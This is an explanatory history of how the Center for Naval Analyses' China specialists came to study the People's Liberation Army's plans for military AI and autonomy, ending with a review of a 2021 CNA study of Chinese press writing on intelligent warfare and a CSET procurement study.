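# How CNA's China Specialists Came to Study Chinese Military AI and Autonomy

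## CNA, its federal research center and its China group

CNA is a nonprofit research organization in Arlington, Virginia. One of its two bodies, the Center for Naval Analyses, works for the Navy, the Marine Corps and other parts of the Defense Department. The other, the Institute for Public Research, works for civilian clients such as the Federal Aviation Administration and the Justice Department. The Center has long employed China specialists who study the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's Communist Party, largely by reading what the PLA publishes in Chinese, a method CNA first used to study the Soviet navy. Between 2017 and 2021 these specialists began studying the PLA's plans for artificial intelligence and for autonomous systems, meaning machines that can carry out a task without step-by-step human direction.

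### The Navy's research center

CNA traces its origins to 1942, when German submarines were sinking ships close to the American coast and the Navy asked Philip Morse, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to assign scientists to the problem. *The Story of CNA* (Boroughs 2017), a history by CNA's executive writer, describes how Morse's group developed a mathematical theory of search, sent civilians to air bases to collect data, and advised crews to set depth charges to explode at 25 feet, when some had been exploding as deep as 75. The shallower setting and a new rule about when to attack raised the aircraft's kill rate fivefold. The Navy kept the group on after the war. In 1962 it merged with several other research groups to become the Center for Naval Analyses, where political scientists worked alongside the mathematicians for the first time. A series of universities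 and institutes held the Navy contract until 1990, when CNA became an independent nonprofit with its own board. CNA added the Institute for Public Research in 1993.

The Center is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a privately run research body that works for a government sponsor under a long-term agreement. The terms are set out under *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rules. An agency may use an FFRDC for a long-term research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. Unlike an ordinary contractor, an FFRDC gets access to sensitive government data, other companies' proprietary data, and the sponsor's employees and installations. In return, it must stay free of conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor, and the government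 does not intend it to use its privileged access to compete with private firms. It can work for other clients, but only on work that the private sector does not otherwise offer.

The centers gave up more than that. They agreed to make no profit, take no commercial clients, manufacture nothing and not compete for federal work, according to *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, then Congress's technology advisory office. The reasoning is that a center with nothing to sell can be trusted with other people's secrets and can judge other people's products. It is also supposed to be freer to say unwelcome things than a government employee, who might find it hard to criticize equipment that his own commanding officer had asked for. The study also recorded standing complaints that the centers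 wanted to pursue free research while sponsors wanted results they could use at once, and that for-profit consultants had learned to offer much the same services. More than 70 such centers had worked for the Pentagon since the Second World War, but by 1995 ten were left. CNA was among the smaller ones, with about 500 staff and $50 million in fiscal 1994.

The Navy pays for the Center's core research through a single line in its research budget, program element 0605154N. The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) lists $45.6 million for fiscal 2016, with $40.1 million for Navy work and $5.5 million for Marine Corps work. The Navy called CNA its only FFRDC and said CNA's analysts work at every level of classification, up to the closed compartments that hold intelligence sources and secret weapons programs. It counted over 400 separate pieces of analysis in the year.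 The topics it listed included "great power dynamics with a special emphasis on China and Russia" and the effect of China's military reorganization on the US Navy, but it gave no dollar figure for China.

The exhibit also describes limits on the Center's independence. A Navy contracting representative reviews and approves every project proposal, senior officers meet several times a year to steer the research plan, and before each five-year renewal of the contract the Navy considers whether it could get the work elsewhere. The Center's analysts therefore have much more independence in what they conclude than in what they study. One of the thirteen categories of Navy work is "CNA Initiated Projects", but those proposals need approval too.

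The budget line has since shrunk. In 2017 the Navy expected it to reach $54.9 million by fiscal 2022. The Department of the Navy's *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026) shows $42.3 million spent in fiscal 2025, $31.7 million enacted for fiscal 2026 and $28.3 million requested for fiscal 2027, a third less than in fiscal 2025. The line is only part of CNA's income. Civilian agencies pay for the Institute's work, and the Office of Technology Assessment found that budget lines of this kind supplied less than a tenth of the money for the Pentagon's centers as a whole. The rest came from the defense programs the centers were working on.

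### What reaches the public

The reports on CNA's website are only a selection of its work. On the page for its *Regional, Strategy, and Policy Analysis Division*, CNA states that it produces some 500 analyses a year and posts those available for public release, but it does not give the share that stays unpublished. Published reports carry a formal marking. *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine* (2021), by David Finkelstein, the historian and retired army officer who built the China group, bears "Distribution Statement A" on its opening page, the Pentagon's label for unlimited public release. Officials probably see a much fuller list than outsiders do. In its 2017 exhibit, the Navy mentioned that CNA's contract requires it to submit all ongoing research to the Defense Technical Information Center, a Pentagon repository, to prevent duplicate studies.

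Any history built on the public papers is therefore partial and likely to date work too late, because a restricted study or a briefing may have come months or years before the first public paper on a subject. In an earlier case at CNA, *Search and Screening*, the book that set out the wartime group's mathematics, stayed classified for more than a decade after the war. The publication dates of the China group's AI papers give only the latest point by which that work had begun.

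### From Soviet journals to Project Asia

CNA's practice of studying a rival by reading its professional journals dates to the 1970s, when James McConnell and his colleagues Robert Weinland and Bradford Dismukes read Soviet naval journals and other Russian-language publications for signs of what the Soviet navy meant to do in a war. McConnell described Soviet writers who implied things instead of stating them, avoided sustained argument and did not point out what was new. An analyst had to know these habits well enough to notice when a familiar formula changed.

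The three CNA analysts argued that Moscow would keep its fleet close to home to guard its nuclear missile submarines in protected waters, later known as bastions. This contradicted the US Navy's view that Soviet submarines would attack shipping across the open oceans, as German submarines had done. Dismukes remembered one admiral asking what they were smoking. The Navy changed its mind only when its own secret intelligence intercepts confirmed the bastion strategy. Countering the bastions then became a foundation of US maritime strategy in the 1980s.

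This is good evidence that close reading can find something real. It should be discounted a little because it comes from a house history, and an institution has every reason to remember the reading that turned out right. The method also depended on confirmation. Until the intercepts arrived, nobody outside the team had a strong reason to prefer its reading of the journals to the Navy's common-sense view.

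The China group began with Robert Murray, who ran CNA from 1990 to 2015 and wanted people who could read Chinese and follow political and military affairs abroad, "especially in China". He hired Finkelstein in 1998. *Dr. David M. Finkelstein* (2001), a Nautilus Institute workshop biography, lists West Point, a signals command, service as an army foreign area officer for China, a doctorate in Chinese history from Princeton, language study in Tianjin, and Pentagon posts that included assistant defense intelligence officer for East Asia and the Pacific. He had also taught Chinese history at West Point. Michael McDevitt, a former naval officer whom CNA hired at about the same time to help manage its Asia work, later said that nobody then had foreseen what China would become.

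The group has had several names, which the public record dates only roughly. It began as Project Asia, part of CNA's Center for Strategic Studies. The project existed by August 1998, because Finkelstein's biography lists a Project Asia paper from that month on a Chinese defense white paper. He was the project's deputy director in June 2001. Some time after March 2014, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, received a newer biography, *Dr. David M. Finkelstein*, that lists him as a CNA vice president and director of the China Studies Division. None of these documents gives the year the project became a division.

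The division's last name change before 2020 is easier to date. It probably came in 2017 or 2018, at about the time CNA was also setting up a center to study autonomy and AI. Boroughs still called the division China Studies in 2017. By February 2019, when the National Defense University Press put online Finkelstein's *Breaking the Paradigm* (2019), a chapter on the PLA's reforms, his title was Director for China and Indo-Pacific Security Studies. *David Finkelstein*, a biography that the commission filed under June 2020, gives the division's full name as the China and Indo-Pacific Security Affairs Division, or CIP.

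An undated CNA page, *China and Indo-Pacific Security Affairs*, describes the division of that name, which had 40 analysts, all with Asian-language skills and experience of living or working in the region. The division had two programs: China Studies, led by Maryanne Kivlehan-Wise, and Indo-Pacific Security Affairs, led by Jeffrey Becker. CNA called the division the largest non-governmental group in Washington working on Chinese and Indo-Pacific military affairs. According to the page, China Studies had supported the government "for more than 20 years", which is consistent with a start in 1998 but also with an earlier one.

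By this time the group was well established in a fairly small field. Scholars of the PLA had met every year in Taipei since the late 1980s. Swaine (2008), in *International Conference on PLA Affairs*, listed CNA as a sponsor of the twentieth-anniversary meeting, alongside the RAND Corporation, the Carnegie Endowment and a research institute of the National Defense University. Finkelstein testified before the congressional commission in 2004 and 2016.

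### A worked example: the 1999 regulations

In June 1999 the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA, issued the New Generation Operations Regulations, a large set of directives on how Chinese forces should fight. They are roughly what Western armed forces call doctrine. By 2000 foreign specialists had begun to see that something important had happened, and in December 2002 CNA and RAND held a two-day conference on the subject. Mulvenon and Finkelstein edited the papers, which appeared in September 2005 as a 399-page volume, *China's Revolution in Doctrinal Affairs*.

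The volume drew on professional writings that the PLA had published, in the original Chinese. During the 1990s Chinese officers and military academics had written a great deal about how war was changing, and the editors judged that this gave them more than enough material. They acknowledged that the authors had used "some (but clearly not all)" of the key writings and that much about the change remained unclear. They also wrote that the body of regulations was "apparently" large and that the PLA had "presumably" tried out its ideas in the field before issuing them. This hedging suggests that the authors lacked access to most of the regulations and were reconstructing them from related books and articles.

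From this material the editors drew three kinds of conclusion.

- **Where the change lay.** The new literature put its weight on the campaign, the level of war between national strategy and the single battle, where a commander has to join many operations into one plan. The volume concentrates on that level for the same reason.
- **Why it came.** Chinese officers had watched American forces through the 1990s and had seen how hard other developing militaries found high-technology war. They also had particular worries, above all the wish to deter Taiwan from drifting further from the mainland, but also distrust of US intentions and concern about India and Japan.
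- **What should follow.** If the PLA meant to fight campaigns differently, it would have to change its field training, the courses at its military colleges, the structure of its forces and the kind of people it recruited.

The conclusion about what should follow is the most useful to a military reader because it can be checked. Training and college courses leave their own traces, which an analyst can look for in later years.

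The PLA's vocabulary was also evidence. For most of the period, the PLA said it was preparing to fight "local wars under modern high-tech conditions". A defense white paper of December 2004 replaced "high-tech" with "informationalized". The editors recorded the change, which came after their conference but before their book. The whole force learns what to prepare for from official phrases like these, so a new one is worth noticing even if it looks like jargon to an outsider.

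Writing of this sort is a good guide to how a military's own professionals imagine the next war, which weaknesses they admit and what direction they want to take, but a much poorer guide to what the force can do. An army may be unable to run the kind of joint campaign an article describes, and that may even be why the article was written. It is also often hard to tell whether an author is reporting settled policy, arguing for a change or repeating approved language, and wider reading only partly solves this problem.

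Specialists had no common way to number the generations of these regulations, despite their importance. In the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of the volume, the 1999 regulations replaced a "first generation" from the mid-1980s. The Diplomat's *When Will the PLA Finally Update Its Doctrine?* (2017) counts the 1999 set as the fourth generation. The two sources are probably counting different things.

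The literature of the 1990s also could not show the pace of change. The 2005 volume described a revolution under way, but in June 2017, according to The Diplomat, the PLA had still not officially released a successor to the 1999 regulations, and the slow revision had become a "bottleneck" for its joint operations and training. New guidance came only in November 2020, when China's state news agency announced trial guidelines on joint operations. Finkelstein called the guidelines the first update in 20 years, and in his 2021 paper he again worked from what the PLA was saying about its new doctrine.

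## How AI entered the China group's work, 2017 to 2020

The earliest public event that connects the China group with artificial intelligence is a congressional hearing on February 23, 2017. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called nine witnesses to discuss Chinese weapons at or near the technological frontier. Kevin Pollpeter, a research scientist at CNA, was one of three witnesses on the third panel, which covered counterspace weapons (those that attack satellites or their ground stations), unmanned systems and AI. The hearing is only weak evidence that CNA was already studying Chinese military AI.

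### The February 2017 hearing

In the hearing's transcript, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Advanced Weapons* (2017), Pollpeter's opening remarks and prepared statement are about space. They cover road-mobile rockets, reconnaissance and navigation satellites, tests of anti-satellite weapons, and the Strategic Support Force, which the PLA had created in December 2015 to command parts of its space and cyber forces. Todd Harrison, a defense budget specialist, spoke about threats to American satellites. Elsa Kania, then an analyst at the Long Term Strategy Group, a research firm, gave the AI testimony.

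Kania also took the commissioners' questions on AI. Pollpeter mentioned AI once, near the end, when the chairman asked what obstacles China faced in developing all these technologies. He thought there were very few, because China had the money and apparently the people. He said it would become more competitive as it responded to market incentives with new technologies, "whether it's AI or other things". He did not discuss how the PLA might use AI.

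The panel's title therefore describes everything the commission wanted to hear about that afternoon, split among three witnesses. It doesn't show when CNA's AI research began, since a witness on space would talk about space even if he were also working on an AI study. The title can still mislead, because Pollpeter's profile on the website of the AI center that CNA opened later that year lists the appearance under the panel's full name without mentioning that his subject was space.

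The testimony is better evidence of how Pollpeter worked. He noted that China's 2015 defense white paper had replaced "local wars under informatized conditions" with "informatized local wars", which he read as placing more emphasis on joint operations and the networks that connect units. ("Informatized" translates the same Chinese term as the "informationalized" of 2004.) When a commissioner repeated his figures for how heavily American forces depend on satellites, Pollpeter clarified that they were Chinese estimates, not his own. Asked about a Chinese moon base, he said that some writings discussed one with military uses but might "not be exactly authoritative", and that he would not put much faith in them yet.

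Kania's testimony shows what readers could already learn from open sources in early 2017. Some Chinese authors expected a "battlefield singularity", a point at which AI makes combat too fast for human commanders to keep up. The PLA was studying Deep Green, an American research program to generate options for commanders automatically, and was looking for ways to automate more of its own intelligence processing and command. Kania thought it was too early to say whether the PLA would be more willing than the US military to remove people from decisions. The full title of her written statement, *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Kania 2017), also refers to a PLA trajectory toward "intelligentized" warfare. She repeatedly told the commissioners that open sources could not establish how well the Chinese systems worked, and she asked for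 more public and classified research.

### The Center for Autonomy and AI

CNA announced its Center for Autonomy and AI (CAAI) on October 20, 2017, according to CNA's *Latest News*. Larry Lewis, a chemist by training, founded and directed the center. He had spent much of his career studying how military operations come to kill civilians. CNA's *Larry Lewis, Ph.D* records that he had been the State Department's senior adviser on civilian harm, had written the 2016 executive order on civilian casualties, and had served on the US delegation to United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons.

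Lewis continued to attend those talks for CNA. In *CNA Statement to UN Group of Government Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon*, Lewis (2018) told the delegates that they were talking past one another, partly because they confused narrow AI, built for a specific task, with a general AI that might never exist. In a report that April, he had argued that relying on a human decision at the moment of firing was too narrow, and that people could reduce the risk to civilians at many earlier points.

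The center's mission was to help American forces make effective use of AI and autonomy. CNA divided the work into four lines of effort:

- **Connect:** bring together government, companies and universities.
- **Analyze:** study matters such as training, doctrine, rapid procurement and testing.
- **Advance:** recommend ways to make US operations more effective while keeping to US principles.
- **Innovate:** develop new approaches to building AI and bringing it into military operations.

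None of the four mentions foreign militaries. The mission statement refers to them elsewhere as unnamed "peer-competitors", some of which were pursuing the technology aggressively.

Andrew Ilachinski, the center's principal research scientist, wrote on its blog in January 2018 that CNA's launch of the center was a "direct result" of the rapid progress in AI. His example was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in the spring of 2016, years before most experts had thought it possible. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, taught itself the game from scratch in about three days and beat the original 100 games to none. *Nature* published that result online on October 18, 2017, two days before CNA announced its center.

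The center's early research was about the Pentagon's difficulties. *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy* (Ilachinski 2017), dated the month the center launched, identified four problems, all of which an analyst could work on without reading Chinese. Companies were innovating faster than the Defense Department could buy, and the department underestimated how unpredictable autonomous systems are. It also lacked an agreed framework for thinking about autonomy, and the design of the systems was disconnected from the planning for their use.

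### Borrowed specialists

The center's team page listed seven people, and the center could call on the rest of CNA, which then had about 600 staff, including more than 250 experienced researchers. Lewis and Ilachinski supplied technical knowledge of AI. The team also included two country specialists, Pollpeter and Samuel Bendett, and Bendett studied the Russian military.

The center apparently borrowed Pollpeter and Bendett, who could each read a rival's publications, from other CNA programs that continued to employ them. Pollpeter's profile on the center's site describes him as a research scientist in the China Studies Division and lists his expertise as "Autonomy, AI and Drones, Defense Technology, China". Bendett's longest post on Russian military AI identifies him as a member of CNA's Russia Program.

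The list shows that CNA regarded China as part of the center's subject and that Pollpeter connected the center with the China group. It is poor evidence of how much work the two groups shared. Pollpeter's profile lists AI as a field, but the publications it names are about space, industrial planning, shipbuilding and cyberwarfare. A new center also has reasons to list as many relevant colleagues as it can. The public record contains no joint budget for the center and the China group and no order establishing shared research. The team page is undated, so it is unclear when Pollpeter joined. The idea of studying the PLA's use of AI could have come from the center, the China group or a Navy sponsor.

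### From satellites to AI

Pollpeter had worked on Chinese military technology for years before he joined CNA. CNA's *Kevin Pollpeter, Ph.D* lists a degree in China studies and earlier jobs as a researcher at the RAND Corporation and deputy director of the East Asia program at Defense Group Inc., a private company. The Jamestown Foundation's *Kevin Pollpeter* shows that he was managing the company's China program when he wrote about China's first space station and the country's 2011 white paper on space. He then became deputy director of a University of California project on innovation and technology in China. In 2015 he testified to the commission on China's space program, and it published his report *China Dream, Space Dream*. He was at CNA by December 2016, when a book on Chinese naval shipbuilding came out that included a chapter he wrote.

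There is no public account of how he came to study AI, but his earlier work covered related problems. In his 2017 statement he described the PLA's idea of "system vs. system operations", in which war is a contest between networks. Each side tries to decide faster than its opponent by shortening the time between detecting a target and hitting it. Kania's Chinese sources expected AI to speed up command in this way. He already followed the PLA's thinking on information warfare, so AI would have looked to him like the next proposed way to speed up those decisions.

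Satellites are a more concrete connection. Many drones depend on a satellite or data link, which an enemy can jam. Kania told the commission that this was partly why the PLA was interested in systems that operate by themselves. A specialist in attacks on satellites would therefore come across autonomy fairly soon, as a way for a weapon to keep working after it loses its link.

His time at the University of California project probably helped too. One of his publications, *Planning for Innovation*, examined China's plans for technology, energy, industry and defense. Those plans are long official documents full of targets and slogans, as is the national AI plan that China released in 2017. Kania had come to AI in a similar way, after writing her undergraduate thesis at Harvard on the PLA's thinking about information warfare.

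AI did not displace Pollpeter's older interests. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's biography, *Kevin Pollpeter*, filed some time after the 2017 hearing, mentions space, military modernization, the defense industry and information warfare, but not AI. His doctoral thesis was about China's decision to send people into space, according to King's College London's *Kevin Pollpeter*. On this evidence, AI was a sideline for him at first, and perhaps for some years.

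### The Chinese announcements of 2017

The subject became much harder to ignore on July 20, 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, released its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. Within two weeks, Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) published an English version, *Full Translation*. Kania was one of the four translators. The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

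Most of the plan covers civilian matters such as farming, courts, hospitals and care for the elderly. A short section on "military-civilian integration" calls for AI to strongly support command and decision-making, defense equipment and "military deduction", which probably means war-gaming. It also calls for research institutes, universities, companies and military industry to coordinate regularly so that technology can pass in both directions between civilian and military use. The section sets no military targets and names no weapons, so a foreign analyst could learn from it what the leadership wanted but not what the PLA would do about it.

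Then, on October 18, Xi Jinping opened the Communist Party's national congress, held every five years, with a report that included a passage on the armed forces. China Daily's *Xi Jinping delivers report to CPC congress, stressing socialism* (2017) gave the party's pledge in awkward English as "speed up development of intelligent military". The PLA calls this process military intelligentization, its broad term for applying AI to all military purposes. Until then, a reader of PLA journals might reasonably have wondered whether "intelligentized" warfare was policy or only a fashion among officers. The report mattered to specialists who track official phrases because it gave this one the authority of the party's leader.

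Neither announcement explains the creation of CNA's center very well. Xi spoke only two days before the launch, and CNA had cleared Ilachinski's paper for public release on October 16. The July plan came early enough to have had some influence, but Ilachinski's account of the center's origins is about AlphaGo and does not mention China. The field of study also predated both announcements, since Kania had testified in February from earlier Chinese writings. The announcements more likely increased demand for this work. American officials now had a Chinese national plan and a leader's instruction to interpret, and they needed people who could explain what the PLA meant by them.

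The first long public answer came from outside CNA, in Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), published that November by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Kania drew on Chinese media, official plans, and academic and technical articles to establish what she called a baseline. She found that the PLA expected warfare to change from "informatized" to "intelligentized," with AI becoming critical to military power. She thought likely uses included autonomous drones, intelligence analysis, war-gaming and support for commanders' decisions. The PLA had begun by closely studying American programs, but she expected its approach to diverge, for instance by using swarms of drones to overwhelm the defenses of US aircraft carriers.

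Kania also warned against treating the PLA as if it held a single view. It did not appear to have a formal AI strategy, and technical officers and commanders probably disagreed. CNA's analysts had faced the same difficulty when reading the doctrine of the 1990s, but it was worse with AI because there was less settled doctrine.

### What the center published about China

CAAI's public output from its first years contains almost nothing on the PLA. The archived blog runs from January to August 2018 and has nine posts. Two introduce the center, two report on the United Nations talks and five are about Russia. China appears only in passing, mainly as a comparison. The focus on Russia is a little odd, because Bendett judged that Western and Chinese efforts were well ahead of Russia's in funding, infrastructure and results. The simplest explanation is that Bendett liked to write short public commentary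 and Pollpeter did not write any for the blog.

The other archived pages don't list any studies of China either. CNA's *Events* page lists the center's opening, a panel on AI in military operations and a live podcast recording about what AI is. The center's ten listed reports cover subjects such as arms control, human control of weapons and AI for the Marine Corps. The closest to a study of China is a report for US Fleet Forces Command on whether unmanned systems at sea could escalate a confrontation between states.

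When the center did write about China, it was usually arguing about American policy. In October 2018 the US government was revising its AI research strategy and had asked for comments. In *Recommendations for the US Government's 2018 AI R&D Strategy Update*, Lewis (2018) wrote that China and Russia both saw AI as a way to counter US military strength, and that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. He argued that both could compel their companies to help, while the US government had to persuade firms such as Google, where military work had raised ethical concerns. He suggested that the United States make more use of its allies' research, an advantage neither rival had. Lewis took China's ambitions as given and did not examine PLA writings.

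This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the blog archive ends in August 2018. More importantly, CNA notes above its list of reports that others are available to US officials with the right credentials, and a study of the PLA's AI plans could be among them. The earliest clear public sign that the China group and the center's technical staff worked together on the PLA is *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, October 2021), which credits Ilachinski as a contributor.

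## The 2021 study of Chinese writing on intelligent warfare

Pollpeter and Kerrigan's October 2021 paper, *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare: A Preliminary Analysis*, runs to 46 pages and rests mainly on 52 Chinese press articles. The authors wanted to know how Chinese writers imagined a war fought largely with AI and autonomous systems, and what that meant for the US military. They found that the writers were still debating the subject, but the authors expected the PLA to adopt the technology anyway, because it was useful and Xi Jinping had ordered its adoption.

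Amanda Kerrigan is the second author, and Kivlehan-Wise, the head of China Studies, approved the paper. It does not describe how Pollpeter and Kerrigan divided the work or what Ilachinski contributed, though he probably checked or explained the technology. Neither Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) nor its page on CNA's website lists a sponsor. The Navy may have asked for the study, or CNA may have proposed it.

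### How the authors chose the articles

The authors searched for two Chinese terms. "Intelligent warfare" (*zhinenghua zhanzheng*) usually refers to the use of AI in fighting, including in particular kinds of combat operations and on the future battlefield. "Military intelligentization" (*junshi zhinenghua*) is broader and covers AI for any military purpose. Chinese writers often use the terms together, and sometimes use the narrower one in the broader sense, so searching for only one would have missed relevant articles.

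The search covered October 18, 2017 to December 1, 2020. It began on the day of Xi's report to the party congress because Pollpeter and Kerrigan wanted to see what the discussion looked like after he endorsed military intelligentization. The starting date seems sound because China Daily's English version of the report includes the concept, although Takagi (2025) states in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* that the 2017 congress did not mention it.

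Because the study included no articles from before the speech, it could not show which ideas the speech had prompted and which ones officers had held for years. Kania had already found several of the same ideas in earlier Chinese writing.

The 52 articles came from six outlets. PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, supplied 69 percent and China National Defense News another 6 percent, so three quarters came from PLA publishers. The other four outlets were Study Times, China Social Science News, Science & Technology Daily and China Youth Daily. More than a quarter of the articles had authors at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's highest-level institute for military science.

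Pollpeter and Kerrigan then coded the 52 articles by theme. Thirty-four discussed cooperation between humans and machines, 31 discussed data, algorithms or computing power, and 11 raised ethical questions. These counts measure how many articles discussed a subject, not how many writers took a given side.

### What the writers expected

In the PLA's account, war has changed in stages. Mechanized warfare replaced human strength with machines and depended on their mobility and destructive power. From the 1990s the emphasis shifted to informatized warfare, in which each side tries to gather information and deny it to the other. In the next stage, intelligent warfare, AI takes over some of the jobs that computers help people do in an informatized force. China's defense ministry said in November 2020 that the PLA had "basically achieved" mechanization and made significant progress on informatization,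 so the articles describe a third stage when the PLA had not yet finished the second.

The writers saw data, algorithms and computing power as the foundations of intelligent warfare. They called data the "new oil". Authors at the Academy wanted the PLA to centralize its databases and use common formats, which suggests it had not yet done so. Some writers expected war to become a contest between algorithms, won by the side that could predict the battle sooner and more accurately. They also thought good data and algorithms would be useless without enough computing power to use them in real time, and hoped quantum or optical computers would supply it.

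The emphasis on data may come partly from one weekly series on military data that the Academy ran in PLA Daily in the autumn of 2019. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite at least three of its installments.

The writers agreed that AI would reduce the need for people on the battlefield. They expected fighting to spread to places where people cannot easily operate, such as outer space, the deep sea and the polar regions. They discussed swarms more than any other unmanned operation. In a swarm, large numbers of cheap drones attack together until they exhaust an expensive defense.

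### Who would be in command

Most of the writers thought people would stay in charge. They argued that people would still have to design, build and manage the machines, that war is a conflict between people whatever weapons they use, and that machines lack human creativity. Some cited the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the decisive factor in war. One added that every weapon has an "Achilles heel", and that humans are better than machines at finding it.

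A minority of the Chinese writers expected machines to replace people eventually, because future battles would be too fast and complicated for a human brain. Machines now support human decisions, and these writers expected those roles to reverse. One cited AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol as evidence.

Writers in the majority also disagreed with each other about how much control people should keep. One wanted commanders at every level to make decisions and issue orders personally, and thought total autonomy would be "a disaster for the whole human race". Two others would have people choose targets and assign missions, then let the weapons scout, strike and assess the damage on their own. Both positions count as human control, but the second would allow a force to use highly autonomous weapons.

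The split between majority and minority seems less tidy than the paper implies. Its footnotes cite articles by Chai Shan, He Lei and Li Minghai as evidence both that people will remain essential and that machines will replace them. These writers may have thought that people would keep some roles and lose others, or that they would keep their roles only for now. The paper doesn't count the writers on each side, so "most" is a judgment by two careful readers.

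### Speed, first strikes and the enemy's mind

Chinese writers expected AI to speed up every step of a military decision. They borrowed their model of those steps, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), from US Air Force colonel John Boyd. Some thought AI could cut decision times from seconds to milliseconds or less. A faster side could also strike first more easily. Autonomous weapons could wait hidden near their targets and attack together at a chosen moment.

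Pollpeter and Kerrigan inferred from such passages that the PLA might seek the advantage of moving first in a war with the United States. They added that its official strategy of "active defense" already allows for first strikes. The inference is plausible but goes well beyond the evidence. One article they cite on first strikes is an ethical review of intelligent warfare, and its authors may have meant the point as a warning. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no discussion of how a first strike might escalate a war.

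Some writers thought cheap robots would make war more likely because fighting would take fewer lives and less money, and weak countries would have a better chance against strong ones. A few expected the opposite. They compared AI weapons to nuclear weapons and thought states would take steps to limit their use.

The writers gave unusual weight to the "cognitive domain", meaning what an enemy perceives and believes. Some considered it the most important part of intelligent warfare. The methods they had in mind included propaganda that weakens an enemy's will to fight, and tampering with the data and software that commanders rely on so that they make bad decisions based on a false picture. One writer gave the example of a drone attack on a Russian air base in Syria, in which Russian troops used electronic warfare to take control of 6 of the 13 drones.

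### Weaknesses and ethics

The writers knew that AI could fail. They described three kinds of weakness:

- An enemy can attack the electricity, networks and command centers that AI depends on.
- Corrupted or deceptive data can mislead it, and people may be unable to tell why it reached a conclusion.
- It can solve only a limited range of problems. A program that masters Go sees the whole board, while a commander has incomplete and contradictory information, and an autonomous weapon may not cope with a tactic it has never met.

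The ethical concerns were also of three kinds. Machines might kill indiscriminately because they cannot tell civilians from soldiers. People fighting through screens might become numb to killing. It might be unclear who was responsible for a wrongful death, since programmers, manufacturers, buyers and commanders would all have contributed. One writer proposed blaming the developer when a system decides by itself, the human operators when people and machines decide together, and the commander when AI only gives advice.

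Pollpeter and Kerrigan took these concerns as a sign that China might be open to talks on rules for military AI, but they were careful not to expect much. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks, China had shown interest in banning only weapons that operate with no human control at all, which would leave most autonomous weapons legal.

### From disagreement to a missing doctrine

The paper's main conclusion about the PLA as an institution is that it had not reached an official understanding of the basic features of intelligent warfare. Pollpeter and Kerrigan inferred this from the Chinese articles they studied. Few of the articles defined intelligent warfare, and the writers disagreed about how much people should control, whether AI would make war more likely, and whether future forces would be huge swarms or smaller, more efficient units. Pollpeter and Kerrigan reasoned that the PLA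 could hardly write doctrine for AI before it had settled what the basic features of intelligent warfare were, so the doctrine probably did not exist yet.

This could be wrong if the PLA had settled the matter in restricted documents while its newspapers went on debating. Outside evidence from the time mostly supports the study. A few weeks earlier, Bassler and Noon (2021) had written in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* that the PLA had adopted neither a definition nor a formal plan. A few months later, *PLA’s Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) described a debate that had intensified, although one assumption in it was that officers and AI would normally make decisions together.

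The best counterevidence is the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, argues that the book made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict, a "decisive doctrinal turn". Pollpeter and Kerrigan do not cite the book. The two readings are partly compatible, because a military can agree that AI will dominate future war without agreeing on how to fight with it. Still, the textbook makes the PLA look further along than the newspapers do.

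### How much 52 articles can show

Pollpeter and Kerrigan cautioned that the articles might not represent official policy, though they could reveal what the wider military community was considering. They also noted that the outlets were not research publications and that their writers often left out technical difficulties, so the survey might not reflect what the PLA was developing or deploying.

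The section on the cognitive domain, for example, cites a writer who claimed, based on unnamed media reports, that the US military had used a brain-control weapon in 2007 to make a large number of Iraqi insurgents surrender. He also said Russia had a "zombie gun" that controls people's thoughts. Pollpeter and Kerrigan repeated these claims without endorsing them. The claims are evidence only of what a Chinese outlet would print.

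Fifty-two articles is a reasonable number to read closely. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used 59 journal articles to study the obstacles to Chinese military AI. But 52 articles are a weak basis for percentages, since each one accounts for about two percentage points. They are also unlikely to be everything the PLA's press published on the subject. Takagi, an officer in Japan's army, read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023 and found 132 that discussed AI. That comparison is rough, because interest had grown by then.

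The work is also hard to check. The reference list names about 40 of the 52 articles, and no table shows how the authors coded each one. Part of the section on cognitive warfare relies on journal articles from 2014 and early 2017, which fall outside the sample. The footnote for the claim that people would control autonomous weapons through the whole OODA loop evidently gives the wrong source, a 1998 essay about Chinese people living overseas, so the strictest position on human control can't be traced.

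### Counting contracts instead

In the same month, CSET published a study of the PLA based on procurement records instead of Chinese writing on intelligent warfare. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) objected that most analysis of military AI dealt with what states hoped to do, not what they could do now. They collected 66,207 records that PLA units and state-owned defense companies had published between March 30 and December 1, 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public equipment contracts. Using keywords and an AI research assistant, they identified 343 of the contracts, or 1.9 percent, as related to AI. They estimated that the PLA probably spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment.

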